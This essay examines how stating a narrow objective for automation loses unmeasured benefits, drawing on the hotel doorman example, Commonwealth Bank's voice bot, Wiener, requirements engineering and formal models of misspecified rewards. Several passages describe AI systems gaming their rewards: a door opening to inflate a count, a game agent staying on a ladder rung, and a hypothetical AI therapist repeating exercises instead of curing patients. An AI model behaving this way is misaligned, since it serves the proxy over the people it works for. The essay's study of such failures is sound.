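# Stating what a system is for, and the unmeasured benefits lost when an activity is automated

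## Purpose, stated objective and the benefits between them

Before a machine can take over an activity, someone has to state what the activity is for. The *purpose* of an activity or system is what the people it affects want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *stated objective* is the written or coded goal by which people design, train or judge it. It is usually narrower than the purpose, because visible output is easy to name and count, while the same activity may also train or otherwise benefit the people who do it, catch errors and keep others informed. An *unmeasured benefit* is something valuable that an activity produces but the stated objective leaves out. Such benefits can disappear when a machine takes over the output, even if the machine fully meets its objective. Researchers have written about this problem in AI alignment (the field that tries to make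 AI systems pursue what people intend), economics, medicine, education and the study of work.

The usual illustration is a hotel doorman. Rory Sutherland, a British advertising executive, described him in the book *Alchemy* (2019), in a passage that the blog post *AI and the Hotel Doorman* reproduces. Management defines the doorman's role as opening the door, then replaces him with an automatic door. The hotel saves his wage and the door still opens, but the hotel no longer has someone to hail taxis, provide some security, discourage vagrants, recognise guests and signal its status by standing there. Sutherland adds that the doorman may have raised the price the hotel could charge for a night's stay, so replacing him could lose the hotel money overall. He calls this mistake the "doorman fallacy".

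This is an illustration, with no named hotel and no room rates from before and after. A list of the doorman's functions also doesn't prove that he was worth his wage. A hotel might go through the whole list, find that its guests order taxis by phone and that the night porter already watches the entrance, and install the automatic door with good reason. But the example does show how much the case for the machine depends on how the job is described. If the description is short enough, almost any machine will look like a complete replacement. The blog post applies the argument to software. According to the post, engineering looks like writing code from far enough away, and AI now produces code faster than people can read it, but writing code was never what held development back. This is also an argument by analogy, and it needs evidence from software development itself.

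### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, provided a real but less tidy case in 2025. The bank's union said it put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line that June. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* described the bot as a screening tool that identified what each caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where appropriate. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles and tied 45 of them to the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The 45 were a small part of the contact-centre staff, which Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error* put at about 2,400.

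The bank's argument relied on one figure, the number of calls that still reached human staff. It claimed the bot had reduced these calls, by 2,000 a week according to Lee in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Staff on the phones reported the opposite. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, call volumes were rising, managers were scrambling to offer overtime, and team leaders were answering calls themselves. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, after a three-week review, the bank reversed its decision. A spokesperson conceded in Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant.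 The bank apologised and let the affected employees choose between staying, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving.

Gediminas Lipnickas, a lecturer in marketing at the University of South Australia, treats the episode as an instance of the doorman fallacy in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The public record supports a weaker conclusion, because the bank did not specify in its statement which considerations the assessment had missed. Lee, relaying the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that the bank conceded calls had risen. If that was the main omission, the bank had misread its own measure, and the staff need not have been doing anything that the measure failed to capture. The union was an interested party, but the bank's retreat gives its account of the phone calls some weight. The case is therefore poor evidence about unmeasured benefits in particular,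 though it is good evidence that a large institution can declare jobs redundant on too thin a description of the work, and that the people doing the work may already have the evidence against it.

The reversal also didn't settle whether a machine could do the job. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* reported that the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in May 2026 that smaller teams would do some of its work. Two months later, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relayed a Bloomberg report that hundreds of chat-support jobs at an outsourcing company in Johannesburg had gone. By then the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without help from an employee. That is a large change in a year, and it may be an improvement for most customers. But the rate is a count of output, and it doesn't show what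 happened to customers with unusual problems, or whether the contractors used to notice anything in those conversations that the bank would have wanted to know.

### Wiener's bottle factory

The general argument is much older than chatbots. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the common reassurance that machines must stay under people's control because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He used the example of programs that played checkers. Such a program scored each possible move by a weighted sum of features, including the pieces gained or lost and their mobility. It then adjusted the weights towards those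 that had gone with winning in past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener argued that the makers of such a machine might eventually work out what it was doing, but that it could finish its task long before they did. Their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything.

The bottle factory combines this delay with a badly chosen goal. An owner programs his factory for maximum productivity, and he may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery works correctly, but the owner gave it the objective of producing bottles when he wanted a profitable business. Wiener saw the same danger in a machine that learned to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted,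 the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

Norbert Wiener concluded from such cases that when people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they have put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Alignment researchers still cite him for this sentence.

The condition in that sentence often doesn't hold for ordinary automation. A hotel can hire another doorman, and the bank kept its 45 roles after a three-week review. Another of Wiener's comparisons fits these cases better. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. Similarly, managers may have full power to stop a machine but lack the information that would lead them to do so. The factory owner was better placed than most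 because unsold bottles can be counted, whereas a hotel can't easily tell how many guests would have returned but didn't.

### Manifest and latent functions

The factory owner chose the wrong target for a new process, whereas the hotel overlooked things that an existing process already did. The sociologist Robert Merton provided terms for the hotel's kind of oversight in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949). A *manifest function* of a practice is a consequence that its participants intend and recognise, and a *latent function* is one that they neither intend nor recognise. Merton's best-known example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. The ceremonies are meant to bring rain, and an observer who checked only the weather would dismiss them. They also bring scattered members of the group together in a common activity and strengthen the group's identity,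 which cloud seeding would not do even if it brought rain.

An unmeasured benefit can be a manifest function as well as a latent one. The doorman hails taxis on purpose and every guest can see him do it, so this function is manifest, and it is missing from the job description only because the person who wrote it considered only the door. His effect on the price of a room, if he has one, may be latent, since perhaps nobody at the hotel has ever connected the two. Someone could learn about the taxis by talking to the doorman, but to find an effect he has never noticed, they would have to watch the work or compare hotels that have doormen with hotels that do not.

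A hidden function may also be harmful. Sutherland counts discouraging vagrants among the doorman's services. It is a service to the hotel and perhaps to its guests, but the person the doorman moves on would not call it one. The purpose of an activity depends on what the people affected want, and they may want incompatible things, so calling an uncounted effect a benefit requires saying who benefits. Automation can end harmful practices that no job description mentioned, as well as useful ones.

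### How a benefit goes missing

Automating an activity can lose a benefit in more than one way, and a remedy for one kind of loss may not help with another. A *by-product* is an effect of doing the activity itself, and it stops when a machine supplies the output another way. The doorman recognises regular guests because he has spent years opening the door to them. Nobody asked him to learn their faces, and improving the automatic door that replaces him would not restore that recognition.

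*Crowding out* is the loss of an unmeasured benefit because resources move to what the stated objective covers. It can happen even when the doorman keeps his job. Suppose the hotel judges him by how few seconds guests wait at the entrance. Waiting time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. He then has reason to stay beside the door, and guests who want a taxi will have to find their own. The benefit competes with the measured output for his time, and formal models of objectives that omit some attributes show how such competition can deplete the omitted ones.

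A *side effect* is a change that a system makes to something outside its stated objective. For example, an automatic door that stands open in winter chills the lobby. This is a side effect even if the doorman never did anything about the temperature, whereas a by-product is by definition something the old way of working supplied. A designer could in principle find the side effect by studying the door alone, but would have to study the doorman to find the by-product.

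Skill is the most studied by-product, and automation can reduce it in two ways. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the machine did the practice work from the start. A porter who used to spot trouble at the entrance, but has relied on a camera system for the past five years, may suffer deskilling. A colleague who joined after the cameras were installed is at risk of never-skilling. While the cameras work, the hotel may see no difference between these two porters and a third who has kept the skill. An *unaided test*, which measures how well people perform once the machine is taken away, would show the difference.

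Detecting other losses requires comparing sites. A hotel chain that automates its entrances could keep doormen at a few hotels and compare room rates, thefts and returning guests between the two groups. The hotels that keep their doormen would be a *holdout group*, meaning people or sites deliberately left without the automation for comparison. Without one, the chain would find it hard to tell whether bookings fell because the doormen were gone or because the season was weak.

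### What the problem is not

AI researchers have given much attention to systems that score well on a metric without producing what it was meant to track, a failure they call specification gaming or reward hacking. For example, a door scored on how often it opened could open and close all night with nobody there, raising its score without letting in any guests. The obvious fix is a better metric for guests let in. The automatic door that replaces the doorman may have no such fault. It opens when a guest arrives and at no other time, and an inspector who tested it against its specification would pass it.

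Commentary on automation often confuses malfunction with the loss of unmeasured benefits. Alongside the Commonwealth Bank, Lipnickas discusses Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain that began to rethink its AI order-taking at drive-throughs after customers complained and posted videos of its glitches. That system did its stated task, taking orders, badly. He also cites a report by the software platform Orgvue, in which up to 55% of companies that had replaced employees with AI acknowledged that they had moved too quickly. Their regret could come from a faulty product, a badly managed change or a lost benefit, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. The cases that matter most here are harder to see, because the machine may do exactly what its owners asked, and do it well.

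The loss of wages when a job disappears is serious, but it too is a separate matter. The doorman bears that loss, and severance pay or another job can make up some or all of it. Neither would restore the recognition of guests at the entrance. If the hotel had kept paying him his full wage to stay at home, he would have lost no income, but the hotel would still have lost everything else he did. Both concerns arose in the Commonwealth Bank dispute, where the union wanted secure jobs for its members and also maintained that the bank still needed them to answer the phones. The bank conceded that the work still needed those 45 people, though it made no general promise about jobs.

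## How a purpose is turned into an objective before design begins

Somebody had shortened the hotel's description of the doorman's job. Software engineers call the work of writing such descriptions requirements engineering. In *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*, Axel van Lamsweerde (2000) defined it as identifying the goals a planned system should achieve, turning them into services and constraints, and assigning responsibility for these to people, devices and software. The people who do this work make a series of choices, and they can leave something out at each one.

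Suppose a university wants to buy an AI writing assistant for its students. Before it can compare products, a committee has to state what an essay assignment is for, which means deciding whose purposes count. It will probably ask lecturers and students, who are easy to reach. It is less likely to ask the person who will teach these students next year and relies on them to arrive able to build an argument. If nobody consults her, the committee will leave out her interest before anyone discusses measurement.

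The committee then has to find out what the people it consulted want. A lecturer may say she wants good essays. She also learns from marking them which students are struggling, but she may not think to mention this because she has never had to ask for it.

Next the committee needs outcomes that would show whether people got what they wanted. Students who have learned to reason should be able to handle an unfamiliar question next year without help. That evidence arrives late and in someone else's course, so a committee that has to buy something this term will probably settle for an earlier sign. It must also be able to measure that sign. Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, asked for requirements that are adequate, complete, consistent, precise and measurable. Nobody can test software against a vague wish. But a benefit that everyone on the committee recognises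 can be left out of the objective because nobody has a way to measure it. The university can count late submissions and check references, but it has no ready way to count the arguments a student has learned to make.

Finally, someone writes the objective as a sentence that fits the tender document: "The assistant shall help students submit well-structured, correctly referenced essays on time." Every phrase reflects something that somebody wanted. The sentence leaves out the student's practice in reasoning, which was too hard to measure, and the lecturer's knowledge of who is struggling, which nobody mentioned. Better measurement could bring back the practice in reasoning, but not the lecturer's knowledge, because nobody had identified it as a benefit to measure.

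### Asking why and how

Requirements engineers have a simple way to recover some of the benefits lost when an activity is automated. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a 2001 survey by van Lamsweerde, defines a goal as an objective that the system should achieve, where the system includes the people around the software. Goals range from broad ones, such as serving more train passengers, to technical ones, such as delivering an acceleration command on time. Engineers ask "why" about a requirement to find the goal behind it, and "how" about a goal to divide it into subgoals, until each subgoal can be assigned to a single person, device or program.

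His main example was a control system for trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. One of the first goals he took from the project's documents was that no train should enter a closed gate. Asking why led to a higher goal, that no train should be on a track switch in the wrong position. The higher goal also requires the gate to be closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position, because a railway whose gates never closed would meet the original goal without keeping trains off those switches.

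The same questions work on the tender document, and two or three are enough to identify both of the benefits that the committee lost. If we ask why students should submit essays on time, the answer is so that the lecturer can mark them. If we then ask why she should mark them, the answer is partly to award a grade and partly to find out who needs help before the exam. If we ask why the essays should be well structured, the answer is that students practise reasoning when they put an argument in order.

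Van Lamsweerde also gives a test for whether a set of requirements is complete. Let *R* stand for the requirements on the software, *As* for assumptions about the people and things around it, *D* for known facts about the domain, and *g* for a goal. The requirements are complete for that goal if

*R, As, D ⊨ g*

which means that *g* follows logically from the other three together, provided they don't contradict each other. In the essay case, the goal that the lecturer finds out who is struggling follows from the submission of essays only if the students did the thinking in them. That is an assumption about students, and until recently it was fairly safe. A writing assistant can meet every requirement in *R* and make the assumption false.

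The test covers only goals that someone has listed. Van Lamsweerde suggests finding many of them by studying the current system, writing down its problems and negating each one, so that "feedback comes too late" becomes "feedback comes in time". This is a sensible way to find what people want repaired, but because it starts from complaints, it will probably miss a benefit that has never failed.

The method can also include goals that are hard to measure. A *soft goal*, such as "students learn to reason", is one that has no clear-cut test for whether it has been met. Analysts can keep it in the diagram and mark each proposed design as helping or harming it. Asking how to meet the soft goal then produces alternatives that analysts would never have found by working from the tender document. The university could buy an assistant that questions a student's draft but doesn't write one, or it could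 hold short oral discussions to see who is struggling while letting the assistant write drafts.

### From purposes down to physical objects

Unlike van Lamsweerde's train example, which started from a document, the *abstraction hierarchy* starts from a whole workplace. Jens Rasmussen of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark developed it for systems such as power plants, whose operators can't directly see the properties they have to control. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) explained in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that each level describes the same system in different terms. An observer can start at any level for the "what", then look one level up for the "why" and one level down for the "how".

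In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) set out five levels for Australia's defence research organisation and illustrated them with an ordinary home. The table applies the same levels to the essay assignment.

| Level | What it describes | In the essay assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What the work system is for, and outside limits on it | Students learn to reason; the lecturer learns who is struggling; the university awards fair grades |
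| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress | Quality of argument, early notice of difficulty, hours spent marking |
| Purpose-related functions | General functions that the purposes need | Reading, planning, drafting, marking, giving feedback |
| Object-related processes | What the physical objects can and cannot do | A draft keeps an argument still while its writer examines it; a marked copy carries comments back |
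| Physical objects | The things themselves | Books, notes, drafts, the finished essay, the mark sheet |

An item at one level can serve several items at the level above. In Naikar and colleagues' example of a home, a telephone line carries both calls and an internet connection, and cooking a meal saves money but adds to the chores. A household that cancelled the line because everyone had a mobile phone would lose the internet too. In the essay assignment, drafting contributes to a finished essay that the university can grade, but it also gives the student practice and leaves evidence of where they got stuck. If an assistant takes over the drafting, the finished essay in the bottom row looks much the same. An analyst has to trace every link upwards from drafting to see the loss, including the links that nobody had in mind when setting the assignment.

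A purpose can also be stated too abstractly. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that higher levels of description leave out detail, which makes a complicated system manageable. But if a committee stops at "students receive a good education", a vendor could claim that almost any product serves that purpose. The useful levels for judging a replacement are probably in the middle, where both the functions and the reasons for them are still visible.

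The hierarchy is less exact than a table makes it look. Lind (2003) argued in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems, even in the field it came from. Naikar and colleagues report that Rasmussen thought the five levels necessary and sufficient, while Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five in every work system. Two analysts could easily put "quality of argument" in different rows. Such a disagreement matters less if they use the table to prompt questions rather than as a finished inventory.

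### Writing the means down as the end

The tender document also wrongly gives the essay as the objective, when for the lecturer it was mostly a means. Philosophers and AI researchers call something wanted for its own sake a *terminal goal* and something wanted for what it leads to an *instrumental goal*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small mathematical example in which rewarding a machine even a little for reaching an instrumental goal does great harm, although that goal is a step towards the terminal one.

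Their system has three states. In the common state it earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where it earns −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal and earn a large reward, *M*. It then returns to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, which earns ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average.

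Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. The system then waits about 100 steps in the common state and spends one step at each goal, so a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer's proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives *M*/20, or 5. Under the proxy, a full cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal, less than a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, would keep the system there.

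The trap depends on the values of *M* and ε. If *M* is 20 and ε is 1/15, the same rule gives the instrumental goal a proxy reward of 1, moving on earns about 1.24 per step, and the system keeps moving. Marklund and colleagues say the mistake is dangerous when high-reward states are hard to revisit, and other states are easy to revisit and lead towards high reward but earn little themselves. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to later work.

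Designers sometimes add such rewards deliberately, to speed up learning. The rewards can also come from data about people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and the assistant can't tell which from the choice alone. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people judge only the rewards collected so far. If people also consider the later rewards they expect from a situation, the method can record that expectation as a reward in itself.

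In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a system to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward gave credit for being near success, and the system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist can earn more by repeating short exercises than by building up to a cure. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but another intermediate goal might then cause the same trouble.

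The essay assignment meets both conditions, at least loosely. Students can submit an essay every week, but learning to reason takes years and can't be collected each term. A product that a university judges by submitted essays can therefore do very well without helping any student learn to reason. This is only an analogy, since a committee can change its mind, unlike the system in the example. But the committee would have to look at something other than essays to find a reason to do so.

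### Why the statement is never complete

A careful committee might try to avoid these problems by writing everything down. Economists and lawyers have studied similar attempts in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to AI. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and real contracts leave much of this out. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop, or to require payment for rotten peas.

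Some of the gaps are oversights, because nobody can think of every circumstance. Others are deliberate, because working out and drafting a term for an unlikely event costs more than it is worth. Still others involve things that the parties care about but no court could observe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to all three in the *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Designers overlook circumstances, save effort, and want things that no known technique can teach a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

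Incomplete contracts still work because people fill in what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier AI safety work, in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that has appeared in its path. A person paid for each box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Such unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms, come from law, custom and ordinary manners.

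This helps explain the hotel's mistake. A job description can be short and still work well because the person in the job supplies the implied terms. A doorman would help a guest who fell on the steps even if nobody had written that down. When managers use the same description to specify a machine, they copy the written terms and leave out the implied ones. Since 2018, language models have learned many general norms from human writing, and these may well include not breaking people's vases. The models are less likely to have learned that this lecturer uses the October essay to decide whom to invite to her office.

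Measuring more items isn't always better, either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, even though scores are easy to measure. Paying for scores can draw effort away from teaching that is harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. The same reasoning could justify leaving "on time" out of the university's tender document.

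### Objections to stating the purpose first

If no statement of purpose can be complete, people may reasonably question whether they should have to state one before they automate. One reason for doubt is that people disagree about purposes. A student may want a good grade for little effort, while the lecturer wants the effort itself. Van Lamsweerde treats conflicts between goals as normal in requirements work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, add that individuals' own assessments of their welfare can't be combined into one coherent measure without a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and any such judgement will go against somebody.

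This means that no single purpose will suit everyone, but the committee can still list who holds which goal and where the goals clash. The methods that van Lamsweerde surveys include ways to draw up such a list and negotiate over it, so the committee would at least know whose purpose it was giving up. The methods are less helpful for choosing between alternative designs, which van Lamsweerde called largely an open problem, and someone with the authority to make that choice still has to make it.

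A second difficulty is that people discover some purposes only once a system is in use. Van Lamsweerde observes that goals can emerge late, when someone asks the reason for a detail that everyone had taken for granted. Parties to a contract sometimes deliberately leave it incomplete because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same choice for AI designers, who can release a system now and revise its objective during use, or wait for better information. The first statement of purpose should therefore be provisional, but it is worth writing before marking is automated, while the lecturer can still answer questions about what she learns from marking her students' work.

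Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, raised a more basic objection. From *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) onwards, he held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and he saw no point in claiming that its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. On this view, the committee should stop asking people what they intend and look at what the essay assignment produces.

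Beer's dictum is good advice about where to look. A committee that followed it might notice the invitations to the lecturer's office, which no statement of intentions had mentioned. As a definition, though, it would make losses impossible to describe. If assistants wrote all the essays, the assignment would produce essays but no practice in reasoning. That would then be its purpose, and nobody could complain that it was failing. Beer's own examples don't support so strict a reading. When his car needed spare parts that the manufacturer moved slowly between repair shops, he guessed that the company saw a way to tie up less capital, while he saw a system for not supplying parts. He accepted that the observer imputes the purpose, so the committee must still ask whose purposes count. Nor does a regular effect have to be called a purpose, as when essay assignments keep some students awake the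 night before the deadline.

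## How an omitted benefit is lost, and why the loss shows late

A benefit can survive being left out of an objective. The university's tender document didn't mention practice in reasoning, but students would have kept practising if the way they wrote hadn't changed. The benefit is lost only when something crowds it out or the activity that produces it stops, and either loss can continue for years before anyone notices.

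### Crowding out with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied crowding out with a mathematical model. In the model, a person wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world but has to work through a robot. She can't list all the attributes, so the robot's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute indefinitely. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

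In symbols, a state of the world is a list of attribute values *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), and the floor of attribute *i* is *b*ᵢ. The person's utility *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if *R*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *R* measures resource use and also rises with every attribute. The robot raises a proxy utility, which depends only on the *J* attributes in its objective, until it can go no higher.

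Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise A + B.

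Suppose the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), no attribute can fall below 0, and the system keeps A equal to B and C equal to D. The table shows the system's values from start to finish.

| Point on the path | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
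| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 80 at the start, so the system has spare resources to raise A and B without lowering C and D. After that, every gain in revenue or engagement reduces diversity and well-being. These trades still raise utility until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best state the constraint allows. The system keeps going because the proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1. The last step in the table adds only about 0.14 to the proxy but lowers utility by almost 2.

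A designer who tested this system briefly would have found a real improvement, possibly a large one. But she couldn't have predicted from that early improvement what would happen if the system kept going.

### When more optimisation must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if such a system's path settles at a final state *s*\*, every omitted attribute *k* is at its floor, so *s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. They call this result unsurprising and add that the final state is not necessarily poor, because that depends on how bad the floors are.

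Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the final state must be bad. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low, and consider all the states that are both possible and at least that good:

{*s* : *R*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

The theorem requires this set to be *compact* for every *u*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If this holds, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor (how low depends on *u*), then maximising any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually brings utility down to *u* or below.

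Compactness fails, for example, when only two attributes matter, utility is their sum, and the resource limit keeps that sum from exceeding 10. The robot can then move everything from one attribute to the other and leave utility at 10 throughout. Crowding out does damage when the exchange gets steadily worse, because each further unit of the favoured attribute either adds less utility or uses more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a condition of this kind, with some technical requirements, is enough to make the set compact. The condition seems to describe many activities reasonably well. A hotel gains little by cutting a guest's wait at the door from two seconds to one, and the doorman may have to give up all his other work to do it.

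The condition on the floor is just as important. In the four-attribute example the floor is 0, so utility can't end below 14.1 and the person loses at most 1.9. If the system had started at (1, 1, 4, 4), with a utility of 10, she would have ended up better off even though diversity and well-being had vanished, so an incomplete objective can improve a bad situation. The theorem also describes a machine that optimises without limit. A weaker machine, or one that somebody switches off in time, may never get past the peak.

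### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that its objective leaves out. Every gain in a suitable proxy then raises utility, because the omitted attributes stay fixed. In the example, C and D stay at 6, A and B rise to 3.74, and utility ends at 19.5, close to the maximum of 20.

This remedy assumes that the robot can hold steady many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit this is difficult. Researchers have written algorithms that attempt it by limiting side effects in general.

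The other remedy is to let the person look at the world at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the robot off. This doesn't protect her from a robot wasteful enough to destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she next looks. With such a robot, her only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the attributes in its objective.

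The person then chooses which attributes to mention by asking how much utility she would gain from devoting slightly more resources to each one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the attribute's *sensitivity*. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start it is 0.25 for A and B but only about 0.08 for C and D, so A + B is the right objective. At the peak all four sensitivities are 0.1, and she should stop. If she arrived when the system was already at (7, 7, 1, 1), she should tell it to maximise C + D, whose sensitivities would be seven times those of A and B.

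For this to work, the robot must change the world slowly relative to how often she visits, and it must not interfere with her ability to give it a new objective. She must also be able to see the whole state of the world, including the attributes she left out. If she left out community well-being because she had no way to measure it, she will have the same difficulty at every later visit.

She could combine the remedies by having the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one in each round and keep the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state, but it needs the strong assumptions behind both remedies.

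### Workers paid for one of several tasks

Thirty years earlier, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had studied a similar problem among human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* considers an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. The argument for paying teachers a fixed salary comes from this work, but its exact result concerns a builder remodelling a house.

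The builder can give attention *t*₁ to courtesy, detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't measure, and attention *t*₂ to finishing on time, which she can. Effort is equally burdensome to him on either task. The homeowner pays him α*x* + β, where *x* is her measure of punctuality, α is the reward for it and β is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to her if *t*₁ is zero.

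If α, the reward for punctuality, is above zero, the builder earns more by moving hours to punctuality, so he moves them all and the job is worthless. He has no financial reason to favour either task when α is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit, so the builder will work up to that limit for a fixed wage and divide his time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no reward for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

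Crowding out works much the same way in this model as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, driving the omitted attribute down to its minimum. But the remedy depends on the worker. A fixed wage succeeds because the builder is already somewhat willing to do the job well. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would have no reason to act if its designer removed every reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that crowding out isn't inevitable. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills without error but can't measure the teaching of reasoning at all, and that its teachers will do some of both without extra pay. The best reward for basic skills is then

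α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ · *c*₁₂ / *c*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning. *c*₂₂ is how quickly teaching reasoning becomes more burdensome as a teacher does more of it, and *c*₁₂ is the amount that work on basic skills adds to that burden. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1 and *c*₂₂ is 2. If *c*₁₂ is 1, the two kinds of teaching compete, and the best reward is 0.5, half the value of the effort on basic skills. If *c*₁₂ is −1, teaching the basics makes it easier to teach reasoning, and the best reward rises to 1.5.

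In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, increasing any attribute always uses up resources that the others need, so the model excludes this helpful case. In real work, someone has to check whether it applies. A program that marks spelling could leave a lecturer more time to comment on arguments, or her department could respond by giving her twice as many students.

Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to divide the work. If teaching basic skills and teaching reasoning are separate tasks, a school can give them to different teachers and reward only the one whose results it can measure. Automation often divides work in a similar way, with the machine taking over the part that is easy to measure and people keeping the rest. But this works only if someone can do the unmeasured part separately. A hotel can install a machine to open the door and hire someone to hail taxis, but it can't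 easily assign someone to get to know the guests, because the doorman did that while opening the door for them.

### By-products that end with the activity

The doorman's knowledge of his guests is a by-product, and the hotel can lose it without any competition for resources. In an example with invented figures, a person costs an organisation 10 a year, a machine costs 4, and both produce the same output. The person's work also produces a by-product worth 7 a year that appears in nobody's accounts. If the organisation buys the machine, its books show a saving of 6, but it is actually worse off by 1 because it has lost the by-product.

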